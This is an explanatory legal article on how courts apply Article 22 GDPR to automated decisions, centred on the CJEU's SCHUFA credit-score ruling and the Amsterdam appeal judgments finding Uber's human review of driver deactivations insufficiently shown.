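# How European courts test human involvement in automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR

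## What does Article 22 forbid, and where must a human come in?

A lender refused a loan to a woman the judges identify only as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

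Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since May 2018, restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are made by a machine alone. It can cover a bank's software turning down a loan or a platform's software blocking a driver's account. Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision beforehand, so firms often answer a complaint by pointing to an employee who looked at the case. The German credit agency SCHUFA answered OQ's complaint similarly, by arguing that it had not made the decision itself. Her complaint led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law.

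### The text of the article

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their ability to pay or performance at work. Although Article 22(1) is worded as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, so it binds a firm even if nobody invokes it.

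Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three cases. The controller is the firm or body that decides why and how to process personal data.

- Contract, point (a): the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- Law, point (b): EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- Consent, point (c): the person has explicitly consented.

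When the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by statute, because Article 22(2)(b) leaves the safeguards to the statute. In practice the difference is small, since the CJEU held that such a statute must grant at least the same rights. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, understates the law by saying only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

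Article 22(4) restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions or trade union membership. Even when an automated decision is otherwise permitted, a controller may base it on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require safeguards.

Three provisions elsewhere in the GDPR oblige the controller to inform the person about such decisions:

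- Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects the data from the person, and the information is due at that moment.
- Article 14(2)(g) applies when the controller gets the data from another source.
- Article 15(1)(h) applies when the person asks for access to his or her data.

Each time, the controller must disclose that automated decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

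### Three conditions, all of them necessary

The CJEU divides Article 22(1) into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way (below, a "significant effect"). All three must be met, so a claim under Article 22 fails if any one is missing.

The GDPR does not define "decision", so the CJEU turned to recital 71, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. According to recital 71, a decision "may include a measure". The recital gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting practices without any human intervention. The judges concluded that the concept is broad enough to include a credit score. Writing about the GDPR's predecessor in *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) had already argued that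 a firm cannot escape the rule by labelling an output a plan or a piece of advice. But he thought the output must bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it.

The word "solely" is the hardest part of Article 22 to interpret. Bygrave proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated when no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome. He rejected the strict reading, under which the rule would never apply because humans write the programs. A decision issued in an employee's name is still solely automated if the employee signs what the system produced without assessing it.

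A firm may also argue that any human contact, however slight, takes a decision outside Article 22. Recital 71 does little to counter this, because it gives the example of recruiting "without any human intervention", and a firm can read "any" to mean that slight involvement is enough. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the British barristers' chambers Cloisters, mentions the long-standing concern about a human in the loop whose involvement is only "light touch". Regulators reply that the involvement must be meaningful. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, draws a similar rule from national decisions and treats review as rubber-stamping if the reviewer has no criteria for judging the output or no authority to depart from it.

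Bygrave calls a decision's effect legal when it alters or determines a person's rights or duties. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. He thought the decision must harm the person in more than a trivial way, which would exclude much advertising, though perhaps not a website that charges some visitors more than others. The effect can be significant even if the person's situation doesn't change. For example, if an employer runs a computerised personality test and hires none of the applicants, the test may still have affected each of them significantly.

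Mike also suggests distinguishing a single missed opportunity, which falls below the threshold, from a flag, a lower ranking or a sanction, which changes a person's standing in a system and therefore their access to later opportunities. On that view, a driver who fails to get one ride has no claim under Article 22, but a driver whose account the platform blocks may well have one, provided software alone did the blocking.

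### Human review before the decision, human intervention after it

The legal effect of human involvement depends on whether it comes before or after the decision takes effect. If prior human review is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Later human intervention is a safeguard under Article 22(3), which lets a person have a human look at the result when the controller has lawfully let a machine decide. The wording presupposes a finished decision because it also gives the person the right to contest it.

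The CJEU held that a solely automated decision with a significant effect is prohibited unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies and the controller also complies with Article 22(3) and (4). A firm that cannot show contractual necessity, an authorising law or explicit consent therefore cannot make such decisions lawful by letting people appeal to a human afterwards.

Suppose that a bank's software marks a loan application for refusal and a clerk presses a button to confirm it. The applicant complains. If the bank admits that the software decided, it takes on a good deal:

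- It has to bring the refusal under one of the three exceptions.
- It has to let the applicant reach a human, state his or her case and contest the refusal.
- It should have disclosed the automated decision-making when it obtained the data, and it must explain the logic on request.
- It has to keep health data and other sensitive data out of the calculation, unless the narrow conditions of Article 22(4) are met.

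If instead the bank maintains that the clerk decided, and a court accepts this, Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply, even though the clerk only clicked once per application. The bank must still meet the duties of every controller, such as having a lawful ground for using the data, keeping accurate records and giving the applicant access to them. It is less certain whether the bank must also explain the logic behind the decision. The information duties apply "at least" to decisions under Article 22, and Mike reports that national courts disagree about whether Article 15(1)(h) also covers other decisions.

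### From the 1995 Directive to the GDPR

The rule is much older than the GDPR. Bygrave traces it to a French statute of 1978, which barred judges from basing any decision that appraised human conduct on an automatically processed profile. Government bodies and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for these decisions. The statute also entitled people to know and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them. Portugal and Spain adopted similar provisions in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the EU included one in Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive.

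The European Commission explained its reasons while drafting the Directive. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose their influence when an institution decides on the sole basis of their "data shadow". In 1992 it warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. People now make a very similar complaint about clerks who confirm whatever the screen shows. For negative credit scores, the Commission suggested that the lender might defer its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case, which would now be called prior human review.

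Article 15 was narrower than Article 22 in some respects, since it applied only to processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of the person. Bygrave therefore thought it did not cover a cash machine that refuses money because the account is empty, but would cover an automated analysis of the customer's payment history. Article 22(1) no longer contains those words, although recital 71 still speaks of evaluating personal aspects. Article 15's only example of a safeguard was an arrangement for the person to put their point of view. The GDPR added human intervention and the right to contest the decision as safeguards, and explicit consent as an exception.

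Countries implement a directive through their own legislation, and they implemented this one differently. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Norway gave people a right that they had to exercise themselves.

Few courts had tested the rule before 2021, and Bygrave's analysis from 2000 partly explains why. He counted four conditions in Article 15(1), most of them ambiguous, with little authoritative guidance on their meaning. He compared the right to a house of cards, because a claimant who failed on one condition failed altogether. Full automation of such decisions was also still far from widespread, so many defendants could presumably name a person who had played some part in the result. The SCHUFA case reached the CJEU in October 2021. As Cloisters points out, the judgment of December 2023 was the first in which the CJEU determined the scope of Article 22. By then the GDPR had applied for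 more than five years.

The wording of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have changed the article's structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the member states' first compromise text, which appeared to drop that change. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), made a smaller clarification, that a firm may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it. The governments announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remained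 in force.

### Who decides what

OQ's case went through each of the institutions that apply Article 22. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, the supervisory authority responsible for SCHUFA. Supervisory authorities are public data protection regulators that examine complaints and can give controllers orders and fine them. In June 2020 the commissioner declined to order anything, saying that nobody had established a breach of the German rules on credit scoring. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, as Article 78(1) of the GDPR allows. A person may also skip the regulator and sue the controller directly, as drivers for Uber and Ola did in Amsterdam.

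The Wiesbaden court was unsure how to read Article 22, so it suspended the case and asked the CJEU for a preliminary ruling, an answer to a question of EU law that the national court then uses to decide the case. It mainly asked whether the automated calculation of a credit score itself counts as a decision under Article 22(1) if another firm "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract.

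SCHUFA tried to have the request thrown out. It argued that a court may check only whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly, and may not review the content of the commissioner's decision. It also argued that the questions could not affect the outcome, because it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the score. The CJEU rejected both arguments. National courts review a supervisory authority's decision on a complaint in full. The national court also decides whether it needs an answer from the CJEU, because it is responsible for the eventual judgment. The CJEU presumes that the question is relevant and refuses to answer only if the question plainly has nothing to do with the dispute, the problem is hypothetical, or the CJEU lacks the material to give a useful answer.

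For the same reason, the national court decides the facts. The Wiesbaden court found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU accepted this finding without testing it and relied on the wording of the referred question for the premise that the score was automated. Its answer depends on both premises. Courts throughout the EU must follow its interpretation of Article 22, but a court that finds that a bank's staff regularly lend to people with poor scores could apply the same interpretation and reach the opposite result. The ruling came more than five years after OQ's complaint and did not end her case, because the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring under Article 22(2)(b).

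## When does a credit score itself count as the decision?

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as a decision when the credit agency's customers rely heavily on it. SCHUFA had argued that the bank had refused OQ's loan and that SCHUFA had only supplied information. If that had been right, SCHUFA would have taken no decision about OQ and would have owed her no explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

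According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, OQ applied in July 2018 for 5,000 euros from EasyCredit, a consumer loan service of the German bank TeamBank. SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a model that served only EasyCredit and drew on TeamBank's own record of defaults. SCHUFA forecasts a person's behaviour by assigning them to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. A score of 85.96% means it expects roughly 86 in 100 comparable borrowers to repay. TeamBank regarded this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and turned OQ down, although SCHUFA's database held no record of payment problems.

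The legal news site JD Supra reports that the Hessian data protection commissioner declined to intervene and concluded, based partly on case law from before the GDPR, that SCHUFA need not disclose its method. On appeal, the Wiesbaden court thought the case depended instead on whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

### Why the Wiesbaden court doubted SCHUFA

The Wiesbaden judges began with banking practice, where in their view the score normally determines whether a bank contracts with someone and on what terms. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports their observation that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan, even if the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. The judges also worried that under SCHUFA's reading, nobody would have to explain the score to applicants.

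The German court asked the CJEU whether a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on it. If the answer was no, the court also wanted to know whether the GDPR allowed Germany to set extra conditions for scoring. The CJEU answered yes to the first question, so it did not address the second.

Advocate General Priit Pikamäe gave his opinion on 16 March 2023, before the judges ruled. An Advocate General is a member of the CJEU who proposes an answer that the judges are free to reject. Pikamäe considered the automated calculation of a person's ability to service a loan to be profiling, according to the CJEU's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023). The judges followed him and cited his opinion on several points, including the breadth of the word "decision" and the gap in protection that SCHUFA's reading would create.

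### The reasoning, step by step

In paragraphs 44 to 46, the judges relied on recital 71 and the wording of Article 22(1) to interpret the word "decision". The article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, so a decision need not change anyone's legal position. A credit agency has no contract with the consumer and cannot refuse her a loan, but its calculated score can still be a decision about her.

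The judges found in a single paragraph (47) that the decision was solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's work was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the calculation as automated in its question. The finding is important for the argument about human involvement because the judges looked for a human at SCHUFA, where the software produced the score, and not at the bank, so a bank employee who looks at the file afterwards does not make the score any less automated.

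The remaining condition, a significant effect, depends on what the bank does with the score. In paragraph 48 the judges adopted the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". A score with that result affects the applicant at least significantly (paragraph 49). The judges concluded in paragraph 50 that if the score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit", calculating it is in itself a decision under Article 22(1).

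The judges went on to check this reading against the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, such as errors and discrimination. SCHUFA's reading would have made the score a preparatory act and the bank's refusal the only decision. Paragraphs 61 to 63 explain what would follow:

- The agency would escape the conditions and safeguards in Article 22(2) to (4), even though its automated score had a significant effect on the applicant.
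- The applicant could not obtain an explanation of the logic from the agency, because the agency would have taken no automated decision.
- The applicant could not obtain it from the bank either. Even if the bank's refusal fell under Article 22, the bank generally does not know how the agency computed the score.

The lawyer Beata Hubrig describes the same problem from the applicant's side in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a commentary for the German site netzpolitik.org. She writes that banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA referred them back to the bank. The judges did not discuss whether a bank could require the agency by contract to supply an explanation. The applicant's right would then have depended on an agreement that neither firm had much reason to make.

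The answer itself is in paragraph 73. A score is "automated individual decision-making" under Article 22(1) if all of the following are true:

- A credit information agency calculates, by automated means and from personal data, the probability that a person will be able to meet payment commitments in the future.
- The agency transmits that value to a third party.
- The third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship with the person.

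The word "implement" extends the test to existing contracts, so it could also cover a bank that cuts a customer's credit limit mainly because her score has fallen.

### Why the applicant need not object

OQ had asked for information and erasure. She did not need to object to automated scoring itself, because Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle (paragraph 52).

Scholars had disagreed for years about whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that people must exercise. Mike counts Brkan, Mendoza and Bygrave among those who read it as a prohibition, along with the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which EU data protection regulators coordinated before the GDPR. Tosoni, and Thouvenin and colleagues, argued that it is a right. The text favours their reading because it uses the word "right".

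In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the CJEU relied more on the structure of Article 22 than on its wording. It read Article 22(2) together with recital 71 and found that solely automated decisions are authorised only in the cases Article 22(2) lists (paragraph 53). A firm may therefore not make such decisions in any other case.

The CJEU reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so a lender whose software refuses 10,000 applicants in a year needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) for each refusal, even if nobody complains. A supervisory authority can also step in without waiting for a complaint. If Article 22(1) were only a right to object, the lender in this case would not yet have breached it, because nobody had objected. Mike thinks the prohibition protects people better because a duty to object would most burden those least able to find out that a lender had used software to assess them.

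The judges wrote in paragraph 71 that if the German rule on scoring were incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and would automatically breach Article 22(1).

### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not define "draws strongly". It did not have to, because the phrase came from the Wiesbaden court's question and the judges took it as given. The judgment also says that the score plays a "determining role" (paragraph 50) and that a poor score leads the bank to refuse the loan in "almost all cases" (paragraph 48). These descriptions are not equivalent, because a bank can give a score heavy weight and still lend to a fair number of people with poor scores. The judges set no percentage and did not say whether "almost all cases" is a minimum or only a description of this banking market.

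German courts then interpreted the test in different ways. According to PayTechLaw, the Bamberg Regional Court found in March 2025 that a score can clearly determine a refusal without being the only reason for it. The court barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score by exclusively automated means and awarded 1,000 euros. A month later, the Bayreuth Regional Court considered it highly unusual in automated mass lending for a lender to approve a loan after a negative SCHUFA result, but accepted that other factors may count for more in large loans.

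Higher courts were stricter. Those in Nuremberg and Munich required specific evidence that the score had determined the individual refusal, and rejected any general presumption that it had. They pointed to German lending law, which obliges banks to consider other factors such as income and assets. In January 2026, the higher regional court in Bamberg went further and took the view that Article 22(1) applies only if the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility (OLG Bamberg, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, in which a bank received the score and then refused the loan.

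The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected the argument from lending law on 21 October 2026. According to Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the court reasoned that a bank's duty to assess creditworthiness independently does not show how much weight the score has in practice. This seems right, because the CJEU's test concerns what the bank does with the score, and a bank required to look at income can still refuse almost everyone with a poor score.

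The judgment also leaves open what a bank employee would have to do for a refusal not to count as relying strongly on the score. In *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, Noguera (2024) writes that a bank employee took the final decision against OQ. The judgment mentions no such employee, so it is not a ruling on how much that person did. Noguera's account of the effect on the market is better supported. Firms had assumed that a human at the last step kept a score-driven credit decision outside Article 22, but after the ruling, that human involvement no longer protects the credit agency if the bank relies strongly on the score.

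If a bank employee gives real weight to other information, the score presumably no longer counts as the decision, because the bank is not drawing strongly on it. But the CJEU did not say what information the employee needs, how much authority they need to depart from the score, or how often they should do so in practice. Other courts have had to work out such criteria, including the Austrian courts that examined an algorithm for assessing jobseekers at public job centres.

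### Three lenders and one score

Suppose that an agency gives an applicant a score of 86% and sends it to three lenders. All three refuse her.

The first lender's software rejects everyone who scores below 90%, so the score alone determined this applicant's refusal. The score is only one part of the lender's wider process, since applicants above that line go through further checks of income and debts. Because the lender drew strongly on the score in this case, the agency's calculation was itself a decision under Article 22(1). No human took part in the refusal, so the lender also made a solely automated decision of its own. The applicant therefore has rights against both firms. PayTechLaw warns lenders about using a score as a knock-out criterion in this way, and advises those who don't want the score to have a determining role to document an overall assessment in which it plays only a supporting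 part.

At the second lender, an employee weighs the score together with income, existing debts and collateral, and a third of applicants with scores this low get their loan. The agency's score is probably not a decision in this case. But a court that looks at the individual refusal, rather than the lender's general record, could still find strong reliance on the score if the employee turned this woman down almost entirely because of the 86%.

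The third lender also has an employee, who opens every file and refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with such scores. That rate seems to match the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA ruling, so the agency's score probably counts as a decision despite the employee's involvement. Whether the lender's own refusal is also solely automated is a separate question that depends on whether the employee meaningfully reviewed the file before refusing.

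The lender might reply that the figure of 97 proves little. People with poor scores often have low incomes or heavy debts too, so a careful employee who never saw the score might have refused most of them anyway. This is a fair statistical point, which the CJEU did not address. A court could test it by looking at applicants with poor scores but otherwise sound finances. If the employee refused them as well, the score determined the outcome. The Wiesbaden court gave evidence of this kind when it remarked that banks refused even loans that otherwise looked worthwhile.

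### Does the same number change its nature?

The 86% in this example is an Article 22 decision when the first lender uses it and probably not when the second does, even though the agency did the same thing each time. Genicot (2023), in *To Score Is to Decide*, welcomed the ruling but found this dependence on the customer's conduct difficult to apply. He notes, citing Binns and Veale, that Articles 13 and 14 require the agency to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, so it would have to know by then how its customers will use the score. He adds that the agency cannot foresee future uses, because credit scores also reach employers, insurers and the rental market.

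Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered it, however the score is later used. The Leipzig Regional Court had come close to that position in May 2024, when it held that an abstract risk of determining influence was enough for a score to count as a decision. It prohibited the automated calculation and forwarding of the scores.

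His proposal is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 22(1), which requires a significant effect, because a score that no one uses has none. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it never sends to third parties and produces only to inform the person concerned. The BGH held that if this is true, the base score does not significantly affect anyone. The US statute avoids this difficulty because it attaches a duty of disclosure to the score itself. It does not prohibit the score, whereas calling a score a decision under Article 22 makes it unlawful unless an exception applies.

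The complaint that the score changes its nature from lender to lender also has an answer. Genicot himself noticed that the CJEU seemed to swap two of its conditions: it used "decision" to discuss whether credit is the right kind of subject, and "effects" to discuss whether the score determines the outcome for the applicant. The BGH has since used that arrangement to treat the calculation as a decision in every case, as Pfitzer explains, and it asks about the third party's reliance only to establish the effect. Only the effect of the decision then varies between lenders, which is less odd, since the same act can harm one person and not another. The agency still cannot tell in advance whether Article 22 applies.

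That problem is more serious the less the agency knows about how its customers use the score. An agency that sells a general score to thousands of firms may not know how most of them use it. SCHUFA was in a different position with TeamBank, for which it ran a special model. An agency can also ask its customers whether they apply a cut-off, and could make the answer a term of the contract. Genicot's objection is strongest for uses that the agency never agreed to or heard about.

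Later German and Austrian rulings give applicants a right to an explanation only if the score played a decisive part in a concrete decision. Hubrig objects that people can then learn how the system works only after it has harmed them.

### Employers, landlords and other rankings

Read narrowly, paragraph 73 covers only credit agencies and the ability to pay. Most commentators expect its reasoning to apply more widely. Genicot thinks it matters wherever one organisation, public or private, produces a score or profile that another uses. Noguera names health, insurance, housing and employment as likely areas. Mike goes furthest, arguing that an intermediate output counts as a decision whenever it materially shapes what happens later. Mike also argues that a series of small automated steps can together fall under Article 22 if their combined effect on someone's livelihood or access to services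 is large enough.

Suppose that an outside company's software ranks 200 job applicants and the employer reads only the top ten applications. For the other 190, the ranking alone determined the outcome. The employer used it to choose whom to contract with, and probably cannot explain how the software produced it. The software company, the employer and a rejected applicant closely resemble SCHUFA, the bank and OQ. Recital 71 also lists performance at work and reliability among the things that profiling may evaluate.

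The analogy is weaker if the employer builds and runs the ranking tool itself. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection, which arose because "three stakeholders" were involved and the one that refused the loan did not have the explanation. An employer with its own tool makes the decision and can explain the ranking, and a court can examine the whole process at one firm by asking whether the final choice was solely automated. But the CJEU's broad reading of "decision" in paragraphs 44 to 46 does not depend on how many firms take part. If an in-house ranking can be a decision too, the employer cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a manager sign the shortlist. The SCHUFA ruling does not settle which view is right.

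Scholars also have to decide which rankings are serious enough for Article 22 to cover. Mike's distinction between a single missed opportunity and a lasting change in a person's standing would exclude many rankings that only determine who gets the next task. The distinction fits hiring less well, because a rejected applicant has missed one opportunity, yet recital 71 gives e-recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

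### How OQ's case ended

OQ won when the case returned to the Wiesbaden court. PPC Land dates the judgment 19 November 2025, while IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, gives 19 December, the date of the court's press release. The court had to decide whether TeamBank "draws strongly" on the score. TeamBank was not the simplest case, a lender that only applies a cut-off. It had told the regulator that it requested the special SCHUFA score for every application and used it at several stages, but also checked income, debts and other data.

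The court held that TeamBank's reliance on the score was enough for the score to count as the decision, whether or not other factors also influenced the refusal. TeamBank used a special scoring model because standard scores did not predict defaults among EasyCredit borrowers well enough, and the court inferred from this that the score must carry substantial weight. The inference is plausible, but a count of refusals would have been more direct evidence, since a bank may pay for a good forecast and still let a high income outweigh it. The ruling does show that a bank can draw strongly on a score without relying on it alone.

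More than seven years after OQ was refused a loan, the court ordered the Hessian commissioner to make SCHUFA explain OQ's own score to her instead of giving general information about its method. The commissioner could choose how to do this. The court also allowed an appeal, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

A year later, the BGH took the view that her right to that explanation did not depend on whether SCHUFA had been allowed to calculate the score automatically. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new German provision on scoring in force since 20 November 2026, now governs whether such scoring is allowed.

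## Why did the Amsterdam appeal court call Uber's human review symbolic?

Unlike in the SCHUFA case, where nobody claimed that a person had worked out OQ's score, Uber claimed human involvement when drivers took it to court in Amsterdam. Uber said its software only raised a suspicion of fraud, and employees then decided whether to deactivate the driver, which means blocking the driver's account, temporarily or permanently, so that the driver cannot earn through it. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021, so Article 22 did not apply. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers because Uber had not shown that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

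The claimants were British drivers and one from Portugal. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain the data platforms hold on them. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing app, control their drivers' data from the Netherlands, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber*.

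### The rulings of 2021 and the appeals of 2023

The drivers first won a case that Uber did not defend. On 24 February 2021 the District Court held that Uber had dismissed drivers by solely automated decisions, and it annulled them. Uber had to restore the accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The blog dates the judgment to 14 April, when the press reported it. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), an Uber spokesperson said the company had not known of the case and called the ruling "automatic and not considered". The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had delivered the summons to Uber's headquarters in Amsterdam. Either way, the court heard only the drivers' version, so the default judgment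 is not evidence of what Uber's staff did.

On 11 March 2021 the same court decided three other cases, which Uber and Ola did defend. The drivers lost most of what they had asked for and appealed. The Court of Appeal ruled on all three on 4 April 2023:

- Uber deactivations (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796). Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud wanted to know how it had reached those decisions.
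- Uber data access (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793). Six drivers wanted their personal data and an explanation of how Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets prices.
- Ola data access (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804). Three drivers asked Ola for their data and for an explanation of its scores, pay deductions and ride allocation.

Fountain Court Chambers, a set of British barristers, calls the three judgments the "Robo-Firing case", although the name fits only the Uber deactivations. The Ola drivers were asking for information about how the platform rated them, paid them and assigned them work.

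### What Uber said its staff did

*Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's defence. Software called ERAF checks for fraud using dozens of rules and issues a signal when it finds something suspicious. Employees on Uber's operational risk team in Kraków then investigate. Internal protocols require them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud. Uber closes the account only if two members of the team agree.

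Uber sent each of the four drivers a message saying that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only driver 3's message described the alleged conduct. Uber later told one of the other three that its software had flagged him for collecting cancellation fees on a disproportionate number of rides in a short period. In October 2023, the remaining two still did not know what the software had detected, and no court had examined whether any of the accusations was true.

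Uber's privacy notice fits badly with its defence. According to BDK Advokati, Uber told drivers in the notice then in force that it used automated decision-making, and gave the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example. A general notice can't prove how employees handled four particular files, but a driver who read it would have had good reason to think that software had closed the account.

### Why the district court accepted the review

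The District Court found that meaningful human intervention had preceded the deactivations. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a note by a Dutch law firm, the court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team used internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and that two employees decided unanimously.

The court did not need proof of any of this, because in Dutch civil procedure a statement by one party counts as proven if the other party does not contest it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the risk team. The paper treats the case as clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. In hindsight, that conclusion was too quick, since the size of a team doesn't show what its members do with the software's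 signal.

As a result, the drivers had no right under Article 15(1)(h) to an explanation of the logic behind the deactivations. Uber only had to give them the personal data it had used. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, ADCU and Worker Info Exchange objected that the March rulings made drivers prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency. The complaint has some force, because a driver in London can hardly know what two employees in Kraków did with his file and would need information from Uber to dispute its account.

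### What was missing from Uber's evidence

On appeal the drivers argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention and that they had never been able to give their side. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Hiessl, 2022), a survey that covers the 2023 judgments despite its date, notes that only the appeal court explained how it assessed the human's role. The court started from the guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, which require more than a token gesture. The employee must be qualified, informed and competent to decide after considering all the relevant sources of information.

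Uber did not show that its employees' review was more than symbolic. It did not explain how they had influenced the decisions on drivers 1, 2 and 4, or make clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court also saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

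Figures showing that the team regularly cleared drivers whom the software suspected might have helped Uber a good deal, as evidence that its members could and did depart from the software's signal. The protocols that Uber relied on describe what employees should do, but don't show that anyone did it for these drivers.

The burden of proof decided the case. Hiessl explains that the drivers had to present a prima facie case, meaning enough facts to make their claim credible. They could do so without inside knowledge by pointing out that Uber had not heard them before it closed their accounts. Uber then had to rebut the claim, and the court required more than an ordinary denial. Because Uber did not meet that requirement, the court could treat the absence of real human involvement as proven. Dividing the burden this way makes sense when one party holds all the records of the review.

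The court found "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention", as translated in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). It did not establish that the Kraków team had simply clicked through the files, and Uber might have persuaded the judges with better records. ADCU later told the press that the court had found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act", which is stronger than what the judges wrote. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

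Driver 3 lost because the driver did not dispute Uber's statement that someone had interviewed them in person before the deactivation. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible, so driver 3 had no right to an explanation of the logic. All four drivers had lost in much the same way in 2021, when they did not contest Uber's description of the risk team.

In the court's reasoning, the missing contact with drivers 1, 2 and 4 and the interview with driver 3 were evidence about whether a person had really decided. BDK Advokati goes further than this reasoning requires when it concludes that people must have a real opportunity to state their view before the controller decides. An employee could in principle review a file carefully without speaking to the driver. A company could also interview a driver and then follow the software regardless, but the court didn't have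 to consider that possibility because nobody claimed that driver 3's interview had been a formality.

### Why deactivation was serious enough

Uber had ended its agreements with the drivers, which had a legal effect. The court found that deactivation also affected them considerably because they could no longer earn an income through the app or recover what they had invested in the work. The accusations could also endanger their taxi licences, and Uber wrote to one claimant in August 2020 that it might notify the police.

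A fraud report from Uber could lead to a driver losing their licence. Hiessl describes British decisions from 2021 that ordered Transport for London to give drivers their licences back. Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers, had withdrawn them without further investigation after ride-hailing operators, mostly Uber, reported fraud. Without a licence, drivers could not work for any other platform either.

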